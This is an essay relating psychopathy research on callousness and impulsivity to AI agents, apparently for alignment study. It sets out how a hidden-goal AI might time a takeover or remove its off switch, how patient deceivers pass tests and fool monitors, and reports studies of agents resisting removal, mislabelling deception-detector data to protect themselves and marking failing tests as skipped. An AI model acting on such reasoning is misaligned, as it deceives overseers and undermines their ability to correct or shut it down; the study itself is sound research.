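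*Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (Blair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004) compared 19 psychopathic people with 21 others in a game in which responding to some stimuli won points and responding to others lost them. Each reward or penalty was 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and participants had to learn by trial and error when to respond. The psychopathic group responded more often when they should have held back. The size of the rewards affected both groups' responses, but the size of the penalties affected only the comparison group.

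A study with the same penalties, *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, did not clearly replicate this. Offenders with antisocial personality disorder, psychopathic or not, tended to make more of these errors than non-offenders, but the difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The size of the penalty made no significant difference in any group. If both groups of offenders do make more of these errors, the cause may have more to do with antisocial behaviour than with callousness.

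Inattention could also explain the errors. In early experiments, psychopathic people did reliably worse when mistakes brought electric shocks but not when they cost money. *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* describes a 1985 experiment in which psychopathic delinquents did worse with money too, when they could win it as well as lose it. The chance of a reward may have distracted them from the penalties. Rothemund et al. (2012) contrast this account, developed by Joseph Newman, with Blair's. In Blair's account, the emotional response is weak but the person still understands what leads to what, whereas Newman's places the fault in attention, with weak emotion as a possible result.

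The physical evidence gives somewhat more support to weak emotion. *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths* predicted that psychopathic prisoners would have a relatively high heart rate after punishment, because they are less likely to stop what they are doing, but found that it was lower. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* describes a simulation that reproduced psychopathic offenders' performance by weakening the associations between stimuli and punishments, which shows that weak learning from punishment could be enough to cause their errors. But a model that learns badly because it ignores penalties might produce similar errors.

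Rats can fear a punishment and still fail to avoid it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, found that rats which kept performing a punished action were no less averse to the punishment than other rats, but had not learned that their action caused it. If some psychopathic people have the same difficulty, they might repeat harmful mistakes without feeling any less fear or guilt, and a shared lack of fear would not explain their behaviour.

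### Could boredom cause cruelty and haste?

Low arousal may add a desire for immediate excitement to a weak fear of what might follow. A person whose nervous system is under-stimulated may find ordinary life dull, and fights, theft and fast driving are ways to relieve the boredom.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has suggested in online discussions that low arousal, which Mealey also emphasised, may be central to the typical case of antisocial personality disorder. He thinks it could have many causes, and that some people may be cruel partly because cruelty makes life less boring. Byrnes says he has low confidence in this conjecture.

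As possible support, he mentions that a low resting heart rate is associated with later violent crime and that stimulant medication improved the behaviour of some severely callous children. If stimulants made children both more patient and more concerned about others, that would be good evidence of a shared cause. But a child who becomes less impulsive may hit people less often without feeling more sympathy for them.

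Byrnes also objects to describing poor scores in passive-avoidance games as a deficit. A player who loses points may not mind losing them, or may have more fun responding every time. The same player could do better than most people in a game where fear of losing is a handicap.

### The patient who could reason but not choose

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, a successful businessman until a brain tumour damaged his frontal lobes and he had surgery. Nerantzi recounts that Elliot became emotionally numb, took foolish risks and was impatient for rewards. Sometimes he couldn't even choose a date for a doctor's appointment. Yet he was still intelligent and could describe his options and their likely consequences.

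Damasio concluded that Elliot's lack of feeling prevented him from giving different options different values, which made his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". On this account, a person needs to feel some preference for the better option as well as know that it will turn out better. Someone who feels nothing at the thought of another person's suffering or of his own poverty next year may therefore ignore both, however accurately he can predict them.

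Elliot is a better example of short-termism than of callousness. He wasn't cruel or manipulative, and most psychopathic people don't agonise over appointments as he did. His injury also came in adulthood, after he had learned how to treat people. Earlier injuries may have broader effects. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both grew up to lie and steal, showed little remorse and did not plan for the future. These cases fit the prediction that an injury will change both traits, but there were only two, and a large injury may damage several separate mechanisms.

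Blair doubts that the two conditions are the same. He argues that damage to the orbital frontal cortex, just above the eyes, can affect how people regulate angry aggression. In his view, the cold, deliberate aggression typical of psychopathy comes instead from a failure to learn moral behaviour. That learning depends on the amygdala, a region involved in fear. If he is right, Elliot's case shows how a person can lose prudence but not how a psychopath comes to lack concern for others.

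### Prudence as a kind of altruism

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that concern for one's own future and concern for other people have a similar structure. A prudent person recognises that the present is only one time among many, all equally real, so a toothache he will have next week gives him a reason to see a dentist today, even if he doesn't feel like going. An altruistic person likewise recognises that he is only one person among many, all equally real, so someone else's toothache also gives him a reason to act.

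Tulane University's *Self-Control Amid Swedish Delights* offers a more psychological version of the comparison. It argues that people can take their future selves' perspectives much as they take other people's, and that doing so makes those future selves' interests matter to them now. Empathy would therefore contribute to self-control as well as morality.

In *Psychopathy and Prudential Deficits* (2013), Gary Watson pointed out that psychopaths often seem as careless of themselves as they are of others, and asked whether this was more than a coincidence. One possible connection is that they can't treat anything as important beyond what they want at the moment. Even their own interests would then matter little to them, so they would not be selfish in the usual sense, despite their reputation for it.

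Nagel's argument doesn't predict that people who lack either prudence or altruism will lack both. It concerns what people have reason to do, and someone may recognise one set of reasons and reject the other. The egoist Nagel tried to refute, for example, accepts reasons to protect his own future but rejects reasons to help others. Even someone who cares only about his own experiences has a reason to prevent his own toothache, because he will eventually feel it, whereas he will never feel a stranger's.

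### Callous people who look after themselves

Some people are callous but still plan prudently for their own future. A fault that causes both callousness and imprudence can therefore explain only some cases of callousness, unless something else can compensate for its effect on planning.

An intelligent person who feels little fear might compensate by learning to calculate the risk of arrest. He would have less reason to compensate for missing guilt, because the harm falls on other people. This would explain how a single fault could leave a person callous but not reckless.

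If prudent callous people have the same fault as reckless ones, they should still respond weakly to threats of pain or shock in the laboratory. If they respond normally, their callousness must have some other source. The third person in the wallet example, who fears punishment but feels no guilt, would be such a case.

Some results give reason to doubt that weak fear makes people impatient. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* reports that poor passive-avoidance learning (trouble learning not to do things that are punished) occurs mainly in psychopathic people with little anxiety. But this same group seemed unusually patient in the weakest of the prison experiments that Sebalo and colleagues reviewed.

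People can also be impatient without caring less about others. Disrupting the left lateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with self-control, made volunteers choose immediate rewards more often, and some impulsive, hyperactive children are not callous. Even if perspective-taking contributes to both generosity and patience, each also depends on other things.

### Which of these faults could a machine have?

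An artificial agent would share the psychopath's short-termism for one of these reasons only if it had the same mechanism. Nerantzi notes that AI systems and psychopaths lack moral emotions for different reasons. Psychopaths are sentient but have abnormal emotional responses, whereas nobody has shown that AI systems are sentient. A machine's lack of guilt is therefore not evidence that it responds weakly to its own losses.

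The perspective-taking theory would apply to an agent that used one process to represent both other people's interests and its own later situation. Damage to that process could make the agent neglect both. But an agent can also calculate the value of a later reward without imagining how it will feel to receive it. And even an agent that used a single process for both might predict other people's reactions and its own future equally well, as a patient con man does, but give other people's welfare no weight in its decisions.

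Weak fear has a closer equivalent in machines that learn from rewards and penalties. If a fault halved the effect of every penalty, an agent might harm people more readily and also take more risks with its own goals, like the second person in the example. If its designers never included a penalty for harming people, the agent would instead resemble the third person and would still avoid whatever set back its own goals. Boredom would matter only if the designers had rewarded novelty or stimulation, as some do to encourage exploration. An agent can lack concern for people without such a drive.

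An agent with a fault like Elliot's would fail to turn accurate predictions into sensible choices. It might neglect people's welfare and its own later rewards, but it would probably also perform badly at ordinary tasks, so engineers would have a good chance of noticing. An agent that values its own goals consistently but places no value on people could pass tests of competence at those tasks.

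## Would an engineered agent without care also be short-sighted?

The argument that an uncaring machine need not be rash has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In humans, callousness and impulsivity occur together because of a particular history of natural selection.
2. An engineered agent doesn't have that history.
3. Nothing else makes an agent impatient when it lacks care for others.
4. So an engineered agent's lack of care gives no reason to expect impatience.

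People who make this argument informally tend to leave out the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Something other than ancestry might connect a lack of care and short-sightedness in a machine, depending on why they go together in people.

| Why the traits go together in people | When an engineered agent would share the link |
|---|---|
| Selection favoured the combination | If similar selection acts on AI systems, or if they copy the combination from people |
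| One mechanism produces both | If the agent has an equivalent mechanism |
| The measures overlap | Never, because there is no real link to share |
| Police and psychologists mostly find the rash ones | Never, though the uncaring machines that people catch may also be mostly rash |

If selection favoured the combination of uncaring and short-sighted behaviour, the argument works unless AI systems acquire that combination in some other way. If a single mechanism causes both traits, the evolutionary premise is at best incomplete. But a machine could still lack care without having that mechanism, for example because its designers never penalised it for hurting people.

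The conclusion that an uncaring artificial agent need not be short-sighted holds as long as callousness and impulsivity are separable, even if every evolutionary account of psychopathy is wrong. The two traits are only loosely linked in people, so callousness is a poor guide to a person's patience and an even worse guide to a machine's.

This conclusion removes one reason to expect an uncaring machine to be impatient, but it doesn't show that the machine would be patient. That depends on how engineers build it and on the conditions in which it operates.

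### How engineers set an agent's patience

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. The designers decide what to reward. Separately, they choose a discount factor, δ, which works as it did in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (machine-learning papers usually write it as γ). The agent learns to maximise:

r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

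Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The weights add up to 1/(1 − δ), which engineers use as a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent looks.

| Discount factor | Horizon in steps | Present value of 100 units in 100 steps | Present value of 100 units in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003 | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37 | 0.004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90 | 37 |

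At a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away still carry 37 percent of the total weight, so the horizon isn't a sharp limit. Under Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for when to wait, an agent with this discount factor should likewise collect a steadily growing reward after about 100 steps. How long that takes depends on how often the agent makes decisions. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second gets through 100 steps in five seconds, while an agent that makes one decision a day takes more than three months.

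A hypothetical delivery robot earns reward only for delivering parcels, and it delivers one every ten steps on average. It can deliver an extra parcel at once by barging through a crowd, but 20 steps later its operators will take it out of service for 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost deliveries have a present value of only 0.12 parcels, so barging is the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth 3.2 parcels, so the robot does better to wait for the crowd to clear. The reward is the same in both cases and gives no weight to the people in the crowd. If the operators never found out, the robot would barge through with either discount factor.

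Other things besides the discount factor limit how far ahead an agent looks. Training usually consists of separate episodes, such as single games or tasks, and a reward that arrives after an episode ends doesn't affect what the agent learns from it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) notes that an agent may plan over a shorter period than its owner cares about, either because of its programming or because looking further ahead takes too much computation. In the paper's model, an agent that has to survive on a limited budget takes risks when its horizon is short, because it has little future to protect. Once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 steps, the risky action is no longer the best one. Designers could therefore make an agent reckless by accident, whether or not it cares about anyone.

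### Amoral calculators

Nerantzi likens AI systems to "successful" psychopaths, who are callous but not impulsive. In her account, these psychopaths score very high on the checklist's interpersonal and affective traits but only slightly high on its lifestyle and antisocial ones. The AI systems she has in mind are agents that engineers build to choose the best means to a given goal. An agent whose goal is to win at chess, for example, might blackmail its opponent. She also compares these agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and selfish person of economic theory.

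The comparison is apt, but it isn't independent evidence that uncaring machines will be patient, because Nerantzi chose the type of psychopath to match the machine. An agent can also choose good means to a goal without being patient. The robot with a discount factor of 0.9, for example, correctly calculates that barging is its best option, given how heavily it discounts later deliveries.

Steven Byrnes gives a better reason to expect patience, although his essay is about ruthlessness. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He asks how an AI could run an innovative company for years or invent a new branch of science. It could never do so by acting at random, so there must be some explanation of how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice:

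- Consequentialism, in which the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them.
- Imitation, in which the system predicts what a skilled human would do and then does that.

Byrnes argues that consequentialist systems are ruthless by default, because they search for any means that works. A rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught. People plan for the future too, but evolution gave them social instincts that restrain them, and he says nobody knows how to program an equivalent. Systems that imitate humans are an exception, since most of the humans they copy aren't ruthless. In February 2026 he thought that language models owed nearly all their abilities to imitation, but that getting far beyond human knowledge would require consequentialism, either in a modified language model or in a new kind of system. A commenter objected that reinforcement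 learning is a growing share of language model training.

An AI that gave almost no weight to next year would not spend years building a company. If developers want AI for long projects, they will have to make it patient, whether or not they manage to make it care about people. Byrnes's argument therefore implies that the most capable uncaring agents would be patient.

He also explains why evolution didn't make humans into ruthless planners. It couldn't give them a direct desire for many grandchildren, and they aren't good enough at long-term planning for ruthlessness to work well. Mealey similarly thought that guilt and affection help people protect their reputations without having to calculate. If both are right, a much better planner could do without such feelings and still avoid the psychopath's mistakes.

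### Would good character last?

Byrnes's essay is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist, who points out that almost none of the minds we know, human or artificial, are ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes replies that humans have social instincts and that language models imitate humans, so neither is evidence about an AI that lacks those instincts and doesn't imitate humans. Commenters on the essay offered several more reasons for optimism.

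One person hoped to rely on character training, which teaches a language model to act like someone with good principles. He thought a good character would more likely than not survive further training, especially if developers kept repeating the character training. Byrnes answered that character training works because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually are. If they usually lied, the same training would produce a model that lies. The more a system learns from its own experience, the further it moves from human writing and the less reason there is to expect character training to work. Developers could use a second, unchanging AI to judge the system's behaviour, but the system might learn to fool it.

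Another commenter doubted that ruthlessness would succeed for long, because others would notice it. He said that if he only pretended to care about his friends and exploited them whenever he could get away with it, he would have fewer close friendships. Overseers can observe an AI more closely than friends can observe each other, since they can record everything it does, examine its internal workings and test it in invented situations.

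Byrnes replied that keeping up a pretence is easy, much like talking about a television character one moment and the actor the next. He thinks lying is tiring because of how it feels, not because it is hard to keep the story straight. That would make it less tiring for a psychopath, who feels little guilt, and for a machine that feels none. He agreed that examining an AI's internal workings might reveal deception, but he warned that trying to train the deception away could teach the AI to hide its thoughts instead.

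A third commenter suggested that ruthless AIs might do a lot of damage without gaining much power, because other agents would recognise them and refuse to deal with them. Byrnes answered that a smart ruthless AI would cooperate whenever that was to its advantage. His answer depends on the AI being patient, because one that cheated at every opportunity would soon run out of partners, as the commenter predicted.

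Another point raised in the discussion was that a narrow system can be ruthless only within its domain. The chess computer Deep Blue would not have given up a pawn to save humanity, but it also couldn't have bribed a judge, because it evaluated only chess positions. Byrnes accepts that narrow systems can be harmless for this reason. He is concerned about systems that can plan about the world in general, and neither he nor the optimists had direct evidence about those.

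### When would an uncaring machine be in a hurry?

Even a machine with a high discount factor might act impatiently if it expected its developers to replace it. Suppose that at each step there is a chance h that they shut it down, after which it gets no more reward. Its effective discount factor is then:

δ(1 − h)

With a discount factor of 0.999 and no risk of shutdown, the agent's horizon is 1,000 steps, and 100 units of reward due in 500 steps are worth 61 now. A 1 percent risk of shutdown per step lowers the effective discount factor to 0.989 and the horizon to 91 steps. The 100 units are then worth only 0.4, so the agent would rather have a single unit immediately. Life-history theorists apply the same reasoning to children who grow up in danger, but it doesn't require an evolutionary history. This effect of shutdown risk is the strongest objection to the numbered argument's practical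 relevance, because developers often replace their systems.

How much the risk of replacement matters depends on what the agent is deciding. If developers replace a system after a year on average, and it deals with the same people once a day, the risk of replacement before the next dealing is about 0.3 percent. That gives an effective discount factor of about 0.997, far above the 0.5 below which cheating was the better strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But the agent would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting long enough to complete a five-year plan. If the shutdown date is known, the agent's horizon shrinks as the date approaches, and on the last day it has nothing to lose by cheating.

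*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, discusses an AI that hides its goal and waits for a chance to seize power. Waiting is dangerous because further training may alter the AI's goal, or its developers may abandon it for a better model. The post suggests that the AI would weigh this "goal decay" against its improving chances of success, and concludes that the first attempt might come from a weaker AI than people expect.

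Suppose the AI's chance of success starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month. If it has a 5 percent chance each month of losing its opportunity, its best time to act is after about 20 months, when its chance of success is about 20 percent. If the monthly risk is 10 percent, it should act after about 10 months, with only about a 10 percent chance of success. The calculation leaves out whatever the AI would gain by continuing to cooperate, which could be a reason to wait longer or not to act at all.

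A comment in *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* points out that developers may discard an AI once they have finished testing it, and that more capable AIs with different goals may soon follow. The earlier AI might try something unlikely to succeed because it won't get a better chance.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses the same combination of discounting and shutdown risk to calculate how much reward an agent would give up to end the risk. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk per step, the agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward, which is the difference between a safe future that starts one step from now (worth 99) and carrying on under threat (worth 50.25). With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, it would give up at most 3.74. The paper concludes that a misaligned agent, one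 whose goals conflict with ours, will almost always try to remove its off switch at some point.

That result changes if the attempt can fail. In the table below, a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown and a successful one ends the risk for good. The agent earns one unit per step, except during the attempt.

| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per step | Value of carrying on | Chance of success that justifies an attempt |
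|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 9 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 91 | 9% |

A higher risk of shutdown makes gambles with worse odds worthwhile. So does greater patience, because a patient agent has more to gain from a safe future. With a 1 percent risk of shutdown, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the required chance of success from 51 to 9 percent. Patience can therefore be a reason to gamble, although a patient agent may also wait for better odds.

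Developers can change the calculation by making the risk depend on behaviour. If the agent in the last row could cut its risk to 0.01 percent by behaving well, an attempt would need a 91 percent chance of success. But if developers replace well-behaved systems as readily as badly behaved ones, the threat of replacement gives an uncaring agent no reason to behave well.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that both the informal and mathematical arguments for expecting AI to resist shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence. The calculations above, for example, assume that the agent gets nothing after shutdown. An agent that only wanted a task completed would lose little if its successor took over the task.

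Experiments suggest that this distinction matters. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested AI agents that use software tools. When the agents acted to preserve something, they cited their own fate as a reason in 37 percent of cases, the task in 30 percent and other people in 19 percent. They acted against a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64 percent) as when it would remove the agent itself (51 percent). But self-interest also seemed to matter. An agent labelling transcripts to train a deception detector mislabelled deceptive ones more often when the detector would monitor that agent (21 percent) than when it would monitor another agent or a human employee (7 percent). As the study acknowledges, the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Resisting removal also doesn't show that an agent is impatient.

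An AI with little time might also never attempt a takeover. In a fictional scenario in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a misaligned AI finds security flaws in its data centre but never tries to take over, because no opportunity is worth the risk of getting caught. A more capable successor later takes over. Commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait?* pointed out that an AI could also trade with people, seek legal rights or argue publicly for its goals, and that its writings might still influence people after it is deleted. They also doubted that early systems would be rational enough to judge correctly when to act.

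### Would competition make machines selfish and hasty?

An engineered agent has no evolutionary past, but AI systems may be starting to evolve. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, examine an argument that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks made in 2023. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that some spread more than others, and that they pass on the traits that helped them spread. Hendrycks argued that competing AI systems will meet all three conditions. Since selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects it to produce selfish AI.

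Boudry and Friederich reply that this process is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Customers can select AI systems for obedience, much as breeders can select animals for docility. Developers also redesign their systems in large, deliberate steps and copy improvements from competitors, so AI doesn't evolve through the small inherited changes typical of natural selection. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be a grave danger if it went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that market selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and eager to please instead of domineering.

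However, an AI can please its users without caring about them, and may do so by deceiving them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models systems that design their own successors. If a system's success depends partly on usefulness and partly on misleading its evaluators, selection increases both. The model treats the two as independent, unlike the traits in a selected package. The paper suggests that tests that don't rely on human judgement could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though systems might still find ways to cheat on the tests.

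This concern has some experimental support. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had AI agents based on six language models compete in simulated bidding across 50 scenarios and revise their strategies after each encounter. Deception emerged as a stable strategy, and the agents increasingly justified or played down their dishonesty. Competition can therefore favour deception even without biological evolution, but real customers can punish a dishonest supplier in ways that a simulation may leave out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that warnings about AI evolution have mostly been abstract and sets up an artificial market designed to meet the conditions for natural selection.

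Selection for deceit doesn't imply selection for impatience. Customers who want an AI to manage long projects will favour patient systems, including patient deceivers. Feral AI could be different, because selection discounts later offspring more steeply the faster a population grows. If the number of AI copies doubled every month, a copy made a month later would count for only half as much, even if every copy survived. Human populations have never grown nearly that fast, so selection could favour much greater haste in software than it did in people. The pressure would ease once the copies ran out of computers to run on.

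### Why a patient agent is harder to catch

A patient agent that doesn't care about others lacks the rashness that gets many psychopaths caught. It has reason to cooperate as long as cooperation serves its goals, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about its motives.

Suppose that 80 percent of AI systems care about people, 10 percent are uncaring and rash, and 10 percent are uncaring and patient. Developers give each system 100 tests. The rash systems misbehave in 5 percent of tests, while the others never misbehave because they recognise that it would be a mistake. About 0.6 percent of the rash systems pass every test, as do all the patient ones. Among the systems that pass, 11 percent are uncaring and patient, up from 10 percent before the tests. Developers who studied only the failures would see only rash systems and might conclude that uncaring machines are always rash. Psychologists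 who studied prisoners may have drawn a similar conclusion about psychopaths.

Developers could make agents short-sighted on purpose by giving them a low discount factor. This would make long deceptions less attractive, but it would also make the agents less useful and, like the robot that barges through crowds, less responsive to later penalties. Tests would be more informative if the agent couldn't tell when people were watching, or if developers could examine its reasoning directly.

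Cooperation that depends on incentives may end when the incentives do. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both sides of whether this is true even of ordinary decency. On the pessimistic side, he says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but an AI far more intelligent than people could find lies that nobody would ever discover, and then nothing would hold it back. On the optimistic side, he says that people also take pride in their virtues, and may want to live up to the standards of someone who can't reward or punish them, such as a fictional character. An AI with similar pride might stay honest even when it couldn't be caught.

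## What do language models trained on human writing inherit?

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of human text, and in doing so it learns which traits tend to go together in people. If callous characters in novels and court reports are usually reckless as well, a model that plays a callous character may also play a reckless one, even though the model, unlike people, did not evolve and never benefited from combining the two traits.

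A language model can learn to pair callousness with impulsivity from human writing, whatever the reason they go together in people. Because it learns from descriptions of people, it could copy the pairing even if it were a false stereotype. But human writing also describes patient villains, such as the swindler who courts a victim for years, so what a model copies may depend on which kind of callous person it is playing. Byrnes credited imitation with nearly all of language models' abilities in early 2026, so the possibility that they acquire the pairing this way should be taken seriously.

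### Impatience that comes with a role

Language models become less patient when they play impatient people. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. The agents all ran on the same small Google model. In each simulated minute, an agent could eat the marshmallow, which earned 1 point and ended its game, or wait. An agent that waited about 20 minutes earned 2 points.

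Across 19,200 runs, 76 percent of the agents waited to the end, but the roles made a large difference. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for an agent told to be a child than for one told to be an adult. The odds were about five times higher for an agent told to crave sweets than for one whose instructions didn't mention cravings. When the researchers left out both age and cravings, nearly every agent waited.

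Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found a similar pattern in dishonest workplace shortcuts, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. Seven recent models chose the shortcut in only 1 of 700 dilemmas when they answered as themselves. When the prompt asked them to assume human impulses, including stress, frustration and a drive for self-preservation, they chose it in 64 of 700. The answers that took the shortcut also contained, on average, more than three of the justifications that criminologists hear from offenders, such as having had no choice, while the honest answers contained almost none.

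Nearly all of those 64 answers came from two models, DeepSeek and Qwen, and four of the seven models never took a shortcut in either role. The prompts also nearly specified the result, since telling a model to play a child who craves sweets is close to telling it to eat the marshmallow. Testing whether models inherit a link between callousness and impatience would require describing a character only as callous and checking whether the model played it as impatient, and neither experiment included such a character.

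### Training models on personality questionnaires

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have the traits of the Dark Triad. They first gave 318 people questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games, then trained eight versions of each of seven models, 56 in all. They used very little training material. The psychopathic version was trained on only the 64 statements of a psychopathy questionnaire, each with the answer ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree") that a highly psychopathic person would give. OpenAI's rules barred 20 of those statements, so its models were trained on the other 44. The Machiavellian version used 36 statements from two other questionnaires.

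The researchers tested the models on the Short Dark Triad, which is scored from 1 to 5 and shares no statements with the training material.

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian statements | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic statements | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic statements | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

In models trained on psychopathic statements, the psychopathy score rose by 1.42 points and the Machiavellianism score by 1.23. The models still ended up with a higher score for Machiavellianism because they had started higher on it.

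The row for Machiavellian training is more informative, because those 36 statements are about lying, flattery, distrust and power, and none is about acting on impulse. Yet the models' psychopathy score rose by 1.70 points, more than their Machiavellianism score did (1.49). The psychopathy scale in the Short Dark Triad covers impulsivity as well as callousness, so the training may also have made the models somewhat more impulsive. Or the models may have changed only their answers to the callous statements. Separate results for each statement would show which happened.

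The size of the rise suggests that the models link these traits more tightly than people do. When two traits are imperfectly correlated, people who are far above average on one tend to be closer to average on the other. If people's scores vary about equally on both scales, a model that copied the human pattern should have shown a rise in psychopathy of less than 1.49 points. The models may have learned a general idea of a bad person, in which every vice goes with every other. Lulla and colleagues cite earlier findings consistent with this, in which models trained on nothing worse than insecure computer code became toxic on unrelated subjects. Alternatively, safety training may have held the psychopathy score unusually low, leaving it more room to rise.

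The extra training changed the models' responses to dilemmas as well as their self-descriptions. In dilemmas where the harm served no good purpose, models without the training endorsed 22 percent of the harmful actions. The Machiavellian versions endorsed 54 percent and the psychopathic versions 50 percent.

But the study didn't test whether the models inherit impulsivity. The human participants played a balloon game that measures risk-taking and a gambling game that includes a measure of impatience. Lulla and colleagues didn't give these games to the models, because the games depend on feedback from one turn to the next and had revealed little about the people. Low empathy, sex and age predicted psychopathy in the human sample, and adding the games didn't improve the prediction.

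If the psychopathic models had played the games recklessly, their training would have explained it, whether or not human writing links rashness to callousness. About a dozen of the 64 training statements concern impulsiveness, thrill-seeking or poor planning. The models learned to agree with "I am an impulsive person" and to disagree with "I always plan out my weekly activities".

### Steering callousness from the inside

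In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) changed the internal activity of a model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of training it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activity into many distinct patterns, called features. The model responded to 140 questionnaire statements twice, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one. Berg and Lulla then amplified the three features that differed most between the two sets of responses. These features were automatically labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

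The steered model's callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73 out of 5, while its ability to recognise emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. In short workplace and social scenarios, it became more willing to take credit for a team's work or report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage. It did not become more willing to hide a car's defect from a buyer or to let a colleague take the blame for its own error. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate processes in the model.

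The game in which the model could mislead another player about payoffs is weak evidence for this. The model gave the same answers with and without steering, but it also gave them when a prompt told it to be deeply Machiavellian, so the game probably couldn't detect a change. The 12 scenarios are better evidence. With the Machiavellian prompt, the model averaged 4.83 out of 5 across them, so the two deception scenarios must have scored at least 8 out of 10 together. Those two scenarios can therefore register deceit, and steering left both at the minimum of 1.

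Still, two scenarios is a small sample, and the boundary between the categories is debatable. The steered model became more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when the model benefited from it. Berg and Lulla count this as exploitation, but many people would call it deceptive. Training also had a different effect from steering. Lulla and colleagues' psychopathic models lied in about half of the cases where lying was to their advantage, compared with about a third for models without that training.

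The manipulation feature increased exploitation but not aggression or callousness, while the "acting without consequences" feature increased both. Separately, the three features raised the average score on the scenarios by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32 points, a total of 0.85. Together they raised it by 0.77, so these figures don't support Berg and Lulla's claim that the combined effect was greater than the sum of the separate ones.

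If a model's vices can be separated to this extent, callousness and impatience might be separable too. The study can't confirm this, because none of its five tests measured risk-taking or impatience. The label "acting without consequences" could equally mean recklessness or acting when there will be no consequences, as a patient cheat would.

### How patient are language models?

Language models usually give patient answers about money when they aren't given a role to play. Ozer and Nti used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. For each of the seven models, they calculated k, the discount rate in the hyperbolic formula. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same questionnaire to compare language models with published figures for people. The last column of the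 table applies the formula to a reward one year away.

| Who answered | k per day | Value left after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient of Ozer and Nti's models | 0.0003 | 90% |
| Least patient of Ozer and Nti's models | 0.006 | 31% |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues' models | Below 0.005 | More than 35% |
| Human controls | About 0.013 | 17% |

If models inherit impatience from human writing, their default answers don't show it. Developers train them further to be sensible assistants, and a sensible assistant recommends waiting for a larger sum.

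The models' patience is easy to reduce, however. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence about being under pressure, k rose 2.8-fold. When they sent the same sentence after the model had already answered the questionnaire, k rose 12.6-fold, enough to raise a k of 0.001 to roughly the human figure. They think the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer. A description of failure and criticism that didn't mention pressure had no clear effect once they excluded answer sets with the same letter for every question. These results look more like compliance with a hint than a loss of self-control.

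Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found inconsistencies. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

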